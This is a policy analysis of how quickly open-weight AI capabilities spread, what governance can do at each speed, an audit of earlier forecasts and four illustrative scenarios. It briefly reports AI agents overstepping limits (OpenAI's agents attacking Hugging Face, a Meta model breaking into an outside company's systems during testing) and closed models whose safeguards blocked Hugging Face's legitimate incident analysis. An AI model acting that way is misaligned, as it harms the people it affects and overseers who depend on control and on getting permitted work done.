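If the Chinese lag grows in 2027, a self-reinforcing lead could be the cause, but so could new chip restrictions and defences against distillation. It would be better evidence of a self-reinforcing lead if the American companies with the most computing power pulled steadily away from other American developers, because the chip controls don't hold any of them back.

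For now, a scenario should assume by default that followers stay close, and should include a growing lead as a separate branch. The next two years matter most for that branch. The AI Futures Project expects AI research to accelerate dramatically in 2027 and 2028, while Chinese chipmakers are still behind.

### States outside the United States and China

Most states can't train a frontier model, so diffusion mainly changes whom they depend on. The Centre for Future Generations warns that AI may concentrate power among model developers, chip suppliers and data-centre owners, which threatens the European Union in particular. In its Decentralised mayhem scenario, European governments value open-weight models because they can use them in public services while protecting sensitive data.

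Price is another attraction, even for American companies. El Financiero reports that Polsia, a San Francisco start-up, cut its monthly AI bill from $1 million to $100,000 by moving most of its work to a model from the Chinese developer MiniMax. A government with a small budget has at least as much reason to switch.

How dependent this makes a state on China varies with where it runs the model:

| Arrangement | Who can cut off the current model? | Who decides whether the state gets the next one? |
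|---|---|---|
| American closed model | The developer or the American government | The developer or the American government |
| Chinese open-weight model on the state's own servers | Nobody in China | The developer or the Chinese government |
| Chinese open-weight model in a Chinese company's data centre | The company or the Chinese government | The developer or the Chinese government |

A state that downloads a Chinese model can keep using it whatever Beijing decides, but it depends on China for better versions. China's draft export rules would let officials withhold them. The state could switch to another country's model, though it would then have to adapt and test its software again. Anthropic's neck-and-neck scenario describes a deeper dependence, in which Huawei and Alibaba data centres spread through poorer countries and give Beijing influence over their economies.

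Owning the data centre doesn't make a state fully independent either. Anthropic cites a Financial Times report that Alibaba and ByteDance train their flagship models on American chips in Southeast Asia. The host governments could close those data centres, which gives them some influence over China. But they would still need American chips to expand them and someone else's model to run there.

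## What governance can still do at each speed of diffusion

A government that hosts foreign data centres can close them even if the models running there are public. Some forms of control therefore survive the publication of weights. But many rules target the first developer, and these last only until others have the same capability:

period of control = time until others have the capability − time to put the rule in place

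Suppose a government needs four months to notice a dangerous capability, test the model and issue a rule. If others catch up after two years, the rule works for 20 months. If they catch up after six months, it works for two. If they need only one month, the rule comes three months too late.

### Stopping the spread or preparing for it

Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang argue for non-proliferation in *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025). They compare advanced AI with nuclear, chemical and biological weapons, which governments keep from terrorists partly by controlling the materials. They propose that governments track advanced chips and stop smuggling, and that developers protect their weights from theft and build in safeguards against misuse. Publishing the weights of a model that could help someone make a biological weapon would defeat much of this effort.

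The main objection to control at the source is that falling costs make it ineffective. Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026) points out that developers increasingly improve models through better algorithms and designs, not just more computing power. American controls limited Chinese companies' computing power, but DeepSeek developed competitive open-weight models anyway.

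Licensing training runs by computing power becomes less effective as algorithms improve. Suppose a government requires a licence for any training run above 10²⁶ operations, and algorithms become three times as efficient each year. A developer could reach the same capability with about 1.1 × 10²⁵ operations after two years and 1.2 × 10²⁴ after four. To continue covering that capability, the government would have to keep lowering its threshold and license more developers each time.

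Supporters of controls reply that a temporary delay still has value. FDD (2025), a Washington policy institute, argues that export controls slow China's training and use of frontier AI and give the United States time to deploy its own. An article in Just Security acknowledges that controls may provide time but questions whether they can still determine who leads in AI. Both can be right, since a delay may help protect institutions such as hospitals even if it doesn't determine who leads.

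The hospital in the earlier example needed 15.5 months to secure its equipment, so a six-month lag left it exposed for 9.5 months. A control that added four months to the lag would reduce the exposure to 5.5 months, provided the hospital started work immediately. If the hospital waited until the weights were public, the control would delay the exposure by four months, but it would still last 15.5 months.

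### Which measures work at which speed

| Measure | Lag of years | Lag of months | Lag of weeks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Licensing a few developers | Covers almost everyone with the capability | Works briefly unless the rules already exist | Fails unless it covers nearly all publishers |
| Staged or tiered access | Can restrict a capability for years | Gives selected defenders a head start | Restricts one model while others offer the same capability |
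| Release standards | Leave time for long independent tests | Need quick tests and wide participation | Need to apply before training ends |
| Controls on chips and hosting | Slow rivals and limit large-scale use | Slow rivals less, but still limit large-scale use | Mainly limit large-scale use |
| Obligations on users | Can follow later | Cover companies that run downloaded models | Become one of the main legal tools |
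| Preparing defences | Allows time to replace equipment | Allows time for many software fixes | Has to happen before the capability appears |

If a capability takes years to spread, a government can concentrate on a few developers. Toby Shevlane's *Structured Access* (2022) describes the kind of access they could offer. The developer lets people use a model, usually through a cloud service, but controls what they can do with it and has to prevent them from copying or modifying it. Rivals can partly get around these restrictions through distillation.

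An American order in June 2026 showed how much power a government has over closed models. On 12 June, the Commerce Department told Anthropic that it needed a licence to provide Claude Mythos 5 and Fable 5 to any foreign person, even inside the United States. Anthropic couldn't check every user's nationality in real time, so it disabled both models worldwide (Khawam, 2026, *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*). The department ended the order on 30 June (Digital Policy Alert, *Commerce Department terminated export controls suspending Anthropic's Claude Fable 5*). Fable returned the next day with more safeguards, but Mythos remained limited to approved American institutions.

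The order came in an unpublished letter, and its legal basis was uncertain. According to an essay on the Harvard Law Review blog, recent regulations suggest that letting a foreigner use a hosted model doesn't count as releasing technology to that person. R Street Institute's *The Fable Fiasco* objected that the government had published no criteria and was already in a legal fight with Anthropic. A scenario with a licensing system should therefore state who grants the licences and what stops officials from using them against a company they dislike.

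If the lag is months, developers can release a model in tiers. Özcan and colleagues would keep most models open and restrict only those that exceed a safety threshold. If such a model had clear scientific value, credentialed researchers could download it, much as UK Biobank gives vetted researchers access to medical data. Other researchers could use it in a sandbox, an isolated environment where they can run experiments without receiving the weights. Some models might be too dangerous for any open tier.

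Sandboxes are safer than restricted downloads, which failed to contain LLaMA. However, neither kind of access can restrict a capability that another developer publishes. In 2025, Anthropic warned that Claude Opus 4 might carry a high risk of helping with weapons of mass destruction. DeepSeek's updated R1, which anyone could download, scored higher on general benchmarks. Those benchmarks don't measure knowledge of weapons, so R1 may have been less dangerous. No common standard required DeepSeek to test for that risk.

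Özcan and colleagues want government AI safety institutes to set standards for releasing models. A developer would present a safety case, a structured argument with evidence that the model is safe enough to release. If every publisher had to spend six months on this, the open-weight lag could grow from six months to a year. If one capable publisher ignored the standard, the lag would depend on that publisher.

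Governments can also offer developers incentives to publish safely. Manhattan Institute's *An American Answer to China’s Open AI Models* proposes protecting American companies from antitrust law when they cooperate against security threats and distillation. In exchange, the companies would publish capable open-weight models on a predictable schedule, after independent risk evaluations. This would probably speed up diffusion, but defenders would know when to expect each release.

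With a lag of weeks, governments have little time to restrict the first developer, so they have to rely on the people who run models and the organisations that attackers might target. They can require hospitals to install fixes quickly, make DNA suppliers screen orders, and hold companies responsible for what their AI systems do. They can also draft emergency rules in advance. Johns Hopkins University recommended this to the US National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA) for models with dangerous biological capabilities, according to NTIA's *Uncertainty in Future Risks and Benefits*. The university wanted the government to have export controls ready, but wasn't asking it to impose them at that point.

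### What a ban can reach after publication

*Open-Weight Diplomacy* (Sharma, 2026) compares Chinese models with equipment from the Chinese telecoms company Huawei. Congress provided about $4.9 billion to remove Chinese equipment from rural American networks, and the work was still unfinished after six years. Removing model weights would be harder. Sharma doubts that a ban on downloads would be lawful, and notes that every restriction Congress has enacted works through government purchasing. For example, a defence law of December 2025 ordered the Pentagon to remove DeepSeek's models from its systems within 30 days.

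The US constitution's protection of free speech may limit the government's power to restrict open weights. In *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights* (2026), Vagle argues that it is unclear whether weights count as speech, but that any licensing system should include protections for speech anyway. A scenario in which the US government suddenly bans open weights should therefore allow for a court challenge.

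A ban could still reach the companies that distribute and run the models. The reporter Tony Peng argues that a ban would stop only law-abiding Americans while criminals abroad downloaded the weights. MacCarthy (2026), in *US Government’s AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models*, replies that most people get models from a platform such as Hugging Face or run them on rented servers, and that American law covers many of those services. He accepts that the law can't easily reach users and data centres abroad, and would seek China's cooperation.

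A hosting ban would have more effect on very large models, because few people own enough chips to run them. But models that fit on a consumer graphics card trail the best open-weight ones by only about six months, so even a perfect worldwide ban would delay home users by no more than that. An American ban would delay them less if they could rent servers elsewhere, and it would hardly affect a foreign intelligence service with its own data centre.

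Khawam concludes that export controls can still work after publication, but only at the right chokepoints. Chips are the clearest example, but control over them may weaken. According to Sharma, eight Chinese chipmakers had DeepSeek's latest model running on their hardware the day it came out in spring 2026.

Requiring an export licence to publish weights could also slow the spread of new capabilities, though not of those already public. Another Just Security article warns that export controls on open models would end open access by forcing developers to check who their users are, and would do little about domestic misuse.

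### The rules in early December 2026

| Rule | Status | What it means for open-weight models |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | In force | Lighter duties, unless the model poses systemic risk |
| US licences for exporting weights | Not enforced | Published weights are exempt |
| US review of frontier models | Voluntary; details unpublished | Reportedly exempt |
| US limits on government purchasing | In force | Some agencies can't use certain Chinese models |
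| US disclosure of Chinese models | Under discussion | Companies would have to reveal that they use them |
| China's export controls | Draft, with registration already required | Publishing a leading model would need a licence, possibly an automatic one |

The EU's AI Act exempts developers of open-source general-purpose models from some documentation duties. The exemption ends if a model poses systemic risk, which the law presumes once training takes more than 10²⁵ operations. The developer then has to test the model, reduce serious risks and report serious incidents, even if the weights are public. ChinaTalk estimates that the largest released Chinese model had used about 2 × 10²⁵ operations, twice that threshold. The European Commission can ask a developer to withdraw or recall a model, but this can't remove copies that people have already downloaded.

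American policy has generally favoured open weights. In 2024, NTIA found the evidence too uncertain to say whether their risks outweighed their benefits, and recommended monitoring them instead of restricting them. In January 2025, the Biden administration introduced a licence requirement for exporting the weights of models trained with at least 10²⁶ operations, but exempted published weights, according to *Commerce Department Publishes Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Rulemaking* (2025). The government no longer enforces that requirement, as Tech Policy Press' *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic’s Mythos But Major Questions Remain* notes. The Trump administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025 went further and encouraged American developers to publish their weights.

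*Open weight models excluded from US frontier model review* (Hess, 2026) reports that open-weight models are exempt from the voluntary review. MacCarthy gives an example of the odd results this could produce. Meta's Muse Spark 1.1, a closed model, got into an outside company's systems during a security test. Meta planned to publish the weights of its successor, which would then escape the review. Reviewers can test an open model with its safeguards already removed, as OpenAI did with gpt-oss. This weakens one argument for the exemption, that testing safeguards is pointless because users can remove them.

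In November 2026, American officials discussed requiring companies that use Chinese AI models to say so on their websites, according to a Reuters report in Hindustan Times. The Treasury and the White House science office wanted to discourage the use of Chinese AI without banning it. It was unclear whether the idea had much support or would become a formal rule.

The proposal would affect adoption more than diffusion, since anyone could still download the models. It could also help officials measure use that is hard to track. But a rule would need to define what counts as using a Chinese model. Airbnb uses Alibaba's Qwen for customer service, while the coding company Anysphere built its own model, Composer 2, on a version of Kimi. A narrow rule might cover Airbnb but miss Anysphere's customers.

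### How incidents and rules change diffusion

Fast diffusion can lead to restrictions that slow it down. In July 2026, after OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, Uren (2026) predicted in *Knives Are Out for Open-Weight AI Models* that open-weight models would soon be capable of similar attacks. He thought neither Washington nor Beijing would tolerate this for long and suspected that the "golden age" of open-weight releases was ending.

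So far, governments have restricted less than he expected. China has drafted export controls, but Moonshot published Kimi K3.1 Pro in November. Thorbecke, in *No, China isn’t killing its open AI (yet)*, reads the draft as a signal that Beijing can stop the releases, although it isn't doing so now. American officials threatened sanctions in July but had not punished any Chinese AI company by mid-November, according to Hindustan Times.

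Restrictions on closed models can also push users towards open ones. Hugging Face tried to analyse the July attack with leading closed models, but the models' safeguards blocked the work. It instead used GLM-5.2, an open model, to examine more than 17,000 recorded events, and finished in hours rather than days. The June order against Anthropic gave foreign customers a similar reason to switch. National Law Review's *Choosing Between U.S. and Chinese AI Models* reports that President Macron of France warned that such orders would harm both the economies that rely on American AI and the companies that sell it.

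More demand for downloadable models would first increase adoption, and would increase diffusion only if it led developers to publish more or better models. In mid-2026, Chinese models already processed about 61 per cent of the tokens on OpenRouter, a service that connects users to many models. But these models are also cheap, so users may have switched because of price rather than the order.

A rule that slows only closed models can shorten the lag between a closed model's public release and an open-weight match. Suppose open-weight developers match a closed model six months after it is completed. If a review delays the closed model's release by two months, the lag falls from six months to four, and defenders who can't use the model during the review lose two months of preparation.

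### Writing about governance without assuming the answer

A scenario in which every ban works, or every ban fails, assumes how effective governance is. The writer should specify who a rule covers, when it takes effect and which copies it can't reach, so that the effect on diffusion follows from those details.

The chance of new restrictions should also depend on the speed of diffusion. Suppose, using invented numbers, that the chance of a serious incident in a given year is 10 per cent with a two-year lag and 50 per cent with a one-month lag. Suppose also that governments introduce restrictions in 60 per cent of years with an incident and 10 per cent of years without one. The chance of new restrictions in a given year is then 15 per cent with the two-year lag and 35 per cent with the one-month lag. Anyone writing a scenario in which diffusion stays fast for five years therefore has to explain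 why governments didn't intervene, or why they failed.

Comparing two versions of the same scenario can test whether a rule would work. Suppose that in March 2028, criminals use an open-weight model to shut down several hospitals, and Washington bans American companies from hosting it. In one version, China also stops its developers from publishing new models. The open-weight lag begins to grow, although the criminals keep the model they have. In the other version, Chinese releases continue and the lag stays at six months. American hospitals also lose a legal way to rent the model for their own defence. Because the attack and the American response are the same in both versions, the comparison shows policymakers how much the ban depends on China's decision.

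## Checking what earlier scenarios assumed, 2019 to 2026

A scenario in which American hospitals depend on China's decisions about publishing model weights would have seemed odd in 2023, when the best-known open models came from Meta. Anyone who reuses a plot, a lag or a score from an older scenario also adopts its assumptions, such as that the best-known open models come from an American company, and some of these are now out of date.

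### How to audit an assumption

The auditor starts by turning the assumption into a sentence that could prove false. "Open source will fade" is too vague, but "by mid-2026 the best open-weight model will be more than 18 months behind" can be checked. The next step is to note when the writer made the assumption, which may be well before publication. The auditor then looks for the outcome, measured in the same way if possible, and classifies any error:

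- Speed: the capability spread faster or more slowly than the writer expected.
- Actor: someone else published, copied or stole it.
- Consequence: it spread as expected, but the harm or benefit came later or not at all.
- Omission: the writer left out a route or a group that turned out to matter.

An audit should judge a scenario by its assumptions about cause and effect, not by whether its story happened, because a scenario isn't a forecast. The British team deliberately left government policy out of its 2023 scenarios, so it would be unfair to fault them for missing a new law.

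### GPT-2 and the fear of immediate misuse

OpenAI announced GPT-2, a language model with 1.5 billion parameters, on 14 February 2019 but at first published only a version with 124 million. The company said in *Better Language Models and Their Implications* that it was withholding the full model because people might use it to write misleading news, impersonate others online, or automate abuse and spam. It released larger versions in May and August and the full model on 5 November.

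OpenAI knew that other researchers could reproduce GPT-2. It hoped that holding the model back would limit how many did so at first and give people time to discuss the risks. In June, Connor Leahy, a student in Munich, announced a replication but then decided not to publish it. On 22 August, Aaron Gokaslan and Vanya Cohen of Brown University published OpenGPT-2, a model of the same size. They had rebuilt the training data from public web pages and put the computing cost at about $50,000.

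The delay therefore lasted just over six months, and the public had a comparable model about 11 weeks before OpenAI released its own. OpenAI was right that others would soon copy GPT-2. Its fears about misuse were premature, since by November it had seen no strong evidence of any. Machine-written spam and fake news sites became common only years later, with much better models. Nobody can know what an immediate release would have led to, so the lack of strong evidence of misuse in 2019 doesn't prove the staged release was pointless.

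### "What 2026 Looks Like"

Daniel Kokotajlo published *What 2026 Looks Like*, a year-by-year story about AI, in August 2021. In the story, OpenAI, Google, Facebook and DeepMind all have giant models by 2022, and start-ups later build apps with similar models. Kokotajlo thus assumed that rich companies would match each other quickly and that everyone else would use what they sold. He did not say when the public would get a comparable model of its own.

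*AI 2027* credits Kokotajlo's earlier story with predicting models that reason in written steps, $100 million training runs and sweeping controls on chip exports. Kokotajlo co-wrote *AI 2027*, so the assessment is not independent, but it admits that the story also got many things wrong. For example, he expected the chip controls in 2024, and the United States introduced them in 2022.

His assumption about access was half right. Several companies did build similar models, and most people do use AI through a company's service. But the story left out public weights, which matter for one of its main themes, AI-driven propaganda, because a company can't cut off a propagandist who has downloaded a model. Even so, propaganda has been less of a problem than many people expected. Discussing *AI 2027*'s record, Second Thoughts quotes an *AI 2027* author as acknowledging that propaganda "hasn't been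 as effective as feared".

Kokotajlo had promised a sequel about 2027 and beyond. OpenAI hired him a year later, which limited what he could publish, according to Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*. The sequel became *AI 2027*, which he wrote with others after leaving the company in 2024.

### Britain's unpredictable open models

In "Unpredictable Advanced AI", one of the British scenarios from 2023, highly capable but unreliable open-source models cause serious harm through misuse and accidents. The scenario gets top scores for capability and access, but only 1 for safety and 2 for use.

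The Government Office for Science had conflicting evidence about whether open models could become this good. An unverified memo, supposedly by a Google engineer, leaked in May 2023 and warned that open models were quickly catching up. But the team thought open-source developers were unlikely to get as much money, data and computing power as the largest companies, and would struggle if progress kept depending on all three. The experts it consulted had also associated fast progress with controlled access.

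AI has progressed quickly, and open-weight models have stayed roughly four to eight months behind the best closed models. The experts were right that companies would keep control of the best models, but they underestimated how soon the public would get models nearly as good.

The scenario is set in 2030, so it is too early to judge as a whole, but some of its details already look doubtful. One of the most serious accidents so far, the attack on Hugging Face, involved OpenAI's own agents. The scenario's low score for use also looks wrong, given how many people already use ChatGPT.

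### Would the gap widen or close?

In *Situational Awareness*, Aschenbrenner predicted "far more divergence" between closed and open models. He argued that nearly all progress in frontier algorithms came from the leading companies, which had stopped publishing their advances. Training costs were also rising, so he had good reason to expect others to fall behind.

*Situational Awareness a two year scorecard* (2026) marks this prediction as "Wrong" because DeepSeek V4 and Qwen 3.7 Max were only about three to six months behind. The verdict is reasonable, but the evidence is weaker than it looks, because Qwen 3.7 Max was a closed model and American government testers put DeepSeek V4 Pro about eight months behind.

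A commenter on the scorecard argued that open models were still far behind and that investors clearly believed closed models had a lasting advantage. The scorecard's author replied that a company can stay ahead without keeping its capabilities scarce. If anyone can download a similar model months later, guarding the original only delays rivals' access to similar capabilities. The author would change the verdict to "Open" if the gap exceeded about 18 months for two consecutive model generations.

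The leaked memo's prediction has held up better, provided we don't read it as a forecast of parity. Open models improved very quickly, but closed ones kept improving too. The straight-line forecast of parity on 3 December 2026 fared worse, since news reports in late November still described China's best models as months behind America's.

Aschenbrenner's reasoning also persuaded people who build open models. According to 4o4-ai's *My bets on open models mid 2026*, Lambert was surprised that closed models hadn't pulled further ahead, even though their developers had far more computing power. He still considered closed models more robust and useful than open models with similar scores. Yoav Artzi, a Cornell professor who also works for Google DeepMind, warned in *Open models, narrow interests, hard questions* that public benchmarks had become a very poor measure of capability. The gap may therefore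 be wider than the scores indicate, but there is no sign that it has grown as much as Aschenbrenner expected.

### What *AI 2027* did with open models

*AI 2027* mentions open-weight models only briefly. In late 2025 of its scenario, the fictional company OpenBrain has a public model called Agent-0. In early 2026, several competitors' models match or beat it, including one with open weights, and OpenBrain responds by releasing the better Agent-1. The main story then follows OpenBrain, the American government and China. China's theft of Agent-2 does more to spread AI than any publication does.

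Agent-0 doesn't exist, so checking this prediction requires a substitute. If we use GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August 2025, the prediction was roughly right, or a little early. The first open-weight model to beat GPT-5's score on Epoch AI's index was Kimi K2.6, in April 2026.

In *It Is Untenable That Near-Future AI Scenario Models…*, Dickson argued that scenarios like this one can't credibly ignore open-source AI. He was wrong that the scenario never mentions open models, but he was right that they have almost no effect on the plot. He gave three reasons why they should:

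- The risks from an open model are harder to control, even if it is behind the frontier.
- Many more people and governments can use it, including North Korea and Iran.
- If the leading companies slow down, the world has to wait longer for advanced AI that could help police the dangerous models already in circulation.

Dickson also found an inconsistency in the story. In February 2028, an OpenBrain model can plan the release of artificial organisms that would probably destroy the biosphere. If open models are a year behind, anyone could have that ability by February 2029. He asked why the story treats the ability as terrifying one year and not worth mentioning the next.

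### Do followers matter?

A co-author of the scenario, apparently Kokotajlo, replied in the comments that he thought open-weight models before 2028 would be too weak to create a dangerous virus on their own. He said they might help people create one, but few groups wanted to. He would worry much more if someone could show him ten groups that wanted such a virus and lacked only the expertise.

He argued that after 2027 the leaders would be too far ahead for open models to matter. A minor laboratory might publish an equivalent of the February 2027 model sometime in 2028, but by then an "army of superintelligences" would be able to find terrorists and limit the damage from their weapons. He said he wasn't confident about this, explained that the authors had very limited space, and encouraged Dickson to write an alternative scenario.

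This is a good defence of a story about who first automates AI research. In September 2027 of the scenario, OpenBrain makes a year's worth of algorithmic progress every week. A competitor six months behind at that pace cannot catch up, whether or not its model is open.

It is a weaker defence when the question is who might get hurt, because that depends on exact dates. OpenBrain starts selling a smaller model, Agent-3-mini, in July 2027. The government believes that terrorists who got its weights would have a significant chance of destroying civilisation. In the ending where the race continues, superintelligence arrives in December. The lag determines whether an open-weight equivalent comes before or after it:

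| Assumed lag | Source of the figure | Open-weight equivalent of Agent-3-mini |
|---|---|---|
| 3.5 months | Epoch AI's average for 2023 to 2025 | About the end of October 2027 |
| 6 months | Working value for late 2026 | January 2028 |
| 12 months | Dickson | July 2028 |

With the shortest lag, the public could have the dangerous model more than a month before any superintelligence could defend against it. Perhaps no developer would publish something so dangerous, or governments would forbid it, but Kokotajlo would need to state that assumption in the story.

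His defence also assumes very rapid progress. AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) found that measurable progress in 2025 had been about 65 per cent as fast as *AI 2027* predicted. Kokotajlo's median date for fully automated coding had moved to 2029. In *AI 2027* it happens in March 2027, so the revised date adds about two years in which open models could cause harm before AI research speeds up dramatically. That makes leaving open models out of the scenario harder to justify, although the 2026 review doesn't make this point.

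Another commenter questioned whether followers would stay behind. Developers had copied reasoning models within months, sometimes for less than $5,000. If the next breakthrough were as cheap to copy, many groups might be able to use one good research paper to turn a mid-sized open model into something much more powerful. Cheap copying worked because developers already had strong models to start from, so such a breakthrough wouldn't put everyone at the frontier. It is still a plausible branch that *AI 2027* doesn't explore.

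Scott Alexander, who helped write AI 2027, predicted in his Astral Codex Ten post *My Takeaways From AI 2027* that governments would restrict open-source AI once AI had mastered hacking, unless developers could guarantee that nobody could train the models to hack. In an August 2026 post on the same blog, *Open Questions On Open Weights*, he still doubted that open weights would last, but he now expected a ban only after a damaging attack. He was neutral about open weights and thought a six-month lead would give closed AI systems time to help people prepare.

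In *AI Researchers and Executives Continue to Underestimate the Near-Future Risks of Open Models*, Dickson complained that Dario Amodei's essay of nearly 20,000 words on the near future of AI never mentioned open models.

### The audit

| Source | Assumption | Outcome by late 2026 | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI on GPT-2, 2019 | Others can copy the model, but withholding it gains time | A public replication took about six months | Right |
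| OpenAI on GPT-2, 2019 | People may use it for fake news, impersonation and spam | No strong evidence of misuse in 2019; such uses spread later with better models | Premature |
| *What 2026 Looks Like*, 2021 | A few companies own the strongest models and others build on them | True of the very best models, but the public can download others that are months behind | Half right; omits open weights |
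| British experts, 2023 | Fast progress goes with controlled access | Fast progress, with open models four to eight months behind | Mostly wrong so far |
| Leaked Google memo, 2023 | Open models are catching up quickly | They improved quickly but remain behind | Right about speed, wrong if it meant parity |
| Aschenbrenner, 2024 | Open models will fall much further behind | No lasting increase in the gap | Wrong so far |
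| *AI 2027*, 2025 | An open-weight model matches the leading public model of late 2025 by early 2026 | Kimi K2.6 passed GPT-5 in April 2026 | Roughly right |
| *AI 2027*, 2025 | Open models hardly matter once AI automates research | AI has not yet fully automated research | Too early to judge |
| Dickson, 2025 | Meta will keep publishing models as they become more dangerous | Meta's flagship has been closed since April 2026 | Wrong about Meta |

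### Errors that keep coming back

Writers often assume that the latest lag between closed and open models will last. GPT-2 took six months to replicate, but 30 months after OpenAI described GPT-3, the public probably still couldn't download a clearly better model. By 2026 the lag was back to several months. Alexander wrote that a lead of about six months had "remained true for several years", but Epoch AI's average for most of that time was 3.5 months, and Dickson had cited a lag of about a year. These figures differ partly because they were measured in different ways, which is another reason to use a range.

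Companies can change how open they are, but writers also treat openness as part of a company's character. Dickson described Meta as "extremely ideologically committed" to publishing its models, and about a year later Meta's best model was closed. OpenAI became more open in August 2025, when it released the gpt-oss models, its first with open weights since GPT-2. State of AI notes that their reasoning was close to that of OpenAI's o4-mini. A scenario should tie each company's openness to its circumstances, such as whether it is behind its rivals or has enough chips to serve its customers.

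People often expect harm to follow soon after a capability appears. OpenAI did in 2019, and *2025 in AI predictions* reviews a forecast that an AI incident would cause billions of dollars in damage or hundreds of deaths within the year, which the reviewer judged "likely false". However, the attacks of October 2026 show that early warnings can come true later. Scenario writers should allow time for models to improve and for criminals to learn to use them, and shouldn't treat a quiet first year as proof of safety.

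Finally, none of these writers expected Chinese companies to become the leading publishers of open weights. In 2023, the British team's examples of strong open models were Llama 2, from Meta, and Falcon, from the United Arab Emirates. *AI 2027* portrays the Chinese company DeepCent as a rival that benefits from theft, not as a publisher. Kokotajlo had predicted the chip controls in 2021, but writers had treated a shortage of chips only as a handicap. It turned out to be one reason for Chinese start-ups to publish their models.

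### Why the assumptions changed

Some writers changed their minds because of evidence. Alexander says he objected in 2016 to OpenAI's original plan to be open because he didn't yet know how much computing power AI would need. He had imagined algorithms that could leak and let anyone run a frontier laboratory. *AI 2027* placed OpenBrain's competitors three to nine months behind it, but its writers now think the top American companies are within about two months of each other. DeepSeek's R1 also led scenario writers to assume a smaller gap between the United States and China.

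Other assumptions went out of date because companies' interests or government policies changed. Meta and Alibaba closed their flagship models although they were still able to publish them. In July 2026, Microsoft (2026) organised an open letter supporting open weights and defending distillation as a widely used technique. Willison, in *Open letters about AI development*, counts 235 companies among the signatories, including OpenAI, and sees the letter as an attempt to head off American restrictions. The letter argues that closed models aren't inherently safe, which may be true, but many of the signatories sell chips or cloud services and would profit from wider use of open models.

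A scenario writer who finds new evidence about costs or lags should change the number in every scenario. If a company changes its policy, the writer should instead add a branch with a stated cause, because the company could change the policy again within months.

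## Building a small scenario set from the estimates

The following example turns estimates of lag, cost and preparation time into a small set of illustrative scenarios covering January 2027 to December 2029. The scenarios have no probabilities attached. They are meant for a hypothetical government ministry that has to decide when to secure hospitals and other critical systems, which companies to regulate, and how far to depend on foreign AI.

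### Six combinations

The example has two axes, the open-weight lag at the end of 2029 and the pace of progress at the frontier. The best closed models gain either 15 or 30 points a year on the Epoch Capabilities Index, and the lower figure is close to their recent pace. Multiplying the lag by the pace gives the gap in points.

The ministry also needs to know whether it can install defences before a dangerous capability becomes public. The example assumes that installing them takes nine months from the closed model's release, between the earlier totals for a browser (4 months) and hospital equipment (15.5 months). AISI's study of the cyber lag doesn't estimate how long defences take, so a real ministry should replace the nine months with its own figure.

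| Open-weight lag | Cause | Gap at 15 points a year | Gap at 30 points a year | Time left after installing defences |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 18 months | Leading developers stop publishing weights | 22.5 | 45 | 9 months |
| 6 months | Present conditions persist | 7.5 | 15 | −3 months |
| 2 months or less | A leak or cheap replication closes most of the gap | Up to 2.5 | Up to 5 | −7 months at best |

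Epoch AI's published scores show how large these gaps are. GPT-5.5 scores about 8 points higher than GPT-5, which scores 24 points higher than GPT-4. A 45-point gap is larger than the 33-point rise from GPT-4 in March 2023 to GPT-5.5 Pro in April 2026.

The gap doesn't measure how capable the public models are. With slow progress and a two-month lag, the best public model at the end of 2029 will be 42.5 points above the best closed model of January 2027. With fast progress and an 18-month lag, it will be 45 points above. A long lag doesn't keep the public models weak, but it gives defenders more time to prepare for each capability.

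### From six combinations to four scenarios

The ministry can drop two of the six combinations because it would make the same decisions without them. With a two-month lag, the gap is at most 2.5 points at the slower pace and 5 at the faster one. Epoch AI's uncertainty range for a single model, Kimi K2.6, is 148 to 159, so the ministry couldn't reliably tell these gaps apart. At either pace, it would have to install defences before the capability appeared. With an 18-month lag, it would have time to spare at either pace and could work through a few developers. The example keeps the faster pace for both lags because it is the harder test.

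The six-month lag is worth keeping at both paces because it means a gap of 7.5 points at the slower pace and 15 at the faster one. With the smaller gap, the ministry could reasonably use an open-weight model for its own cyber defence, but with the larger gap it would probably want a closed one. During nine months of installation work, models would advance about 11 points at the slower pace and 22.5 at the faster one. Some defences could be out of date by the time they were ready.

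This leaves three scenarios with the same pace and different lags, and two with the same lag and different paces. The ministry can therefore examine the effect of each axis separately. Other users might choose different scenarios. Britain's health department chose only three of the five British scenarios for its own study, all with advanced AI, according to the Government Office for Science.

### Four outlines

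In Releases Stop, criminals use a Chinese open-weight model to shut down hospitals in China in mid-2028, so Beijing bans Chinese developers from publishing new weights. By mid-2029, the best public model is 18 months behind the frontier, and American and European publishers keep the lag from growing. Attackers still have the old models, but defenders can finish preparing for each new capability nine months before it becomes public. Only the United States and China can build frontier models, so other governments depend on one of them for access. Regulators can control new capabilities through a few developers, provided nobody steals the weights.

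In the Steady Catch-up scenario, frontier models improve at today's pace and Chinese developers publish equivalents about six months later. Each dangerous capability becomes public three months before critical systems are ready for it, and attacks become more frequent. The United States and China remain the only countries that build frontier models, while dozens of others run Chinese models on their own servers. Regulators can close that three-month gap by arranging for defenders to use closed models three months before release. They can also stop domestic companies from hosting a dangerous model, but they can't recall copies abroad.

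In Fast Catch-up, AI speeds up research for both leaders and followers, so the frontier advances twice as fast and the lag stays at six months. Critical systems are again exposed for three months at a time, but dangerous capabilities appear about twice as often, and hospitals are still installing one set of fixes when they need the next. The United States and China pull away from countries that rely on published models, which are now 15 points behind. New rules come too late to control a capability for long, so governments draft emergency rules in advance. The ministry also signs contracts for access to closed models.

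In Cheap Copies, an American developer's training methods leak in early 2029, and a dozen other developers use them to match each new frontier model within two months. Several publish their weights, which gives criminals nearly the best models and leaves critical systems exposed for seven months at a time. Dozens of states can run these models, but the United States and China can run far more copies and remain the strongest powers. Rules for the original developer soon lose their effect, so governments rely on chip controls, duties for companies that run models, and defences prepared in advance. By late 2029, after several serious attacks, they are negotiating a joint ban on new releases.

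### Checking the set for consistency

Someone has to fund every model that a scenario assumes will be released publicly. By the earlier cost formula, a developer that stays six months behind the leader without copying must spend 21 to 30 per cent of what the leader currently spends. According to ChinaTalk, Chinese companies have given up revenue in return for worldwide use and recognition, so Steady Catch-up depends on investors continuing to accept that trade. Staying 18 months behind takes only a few per cent of the leader's spending, so smaller publishers could plausibly hold the lag there in Releases Stop.

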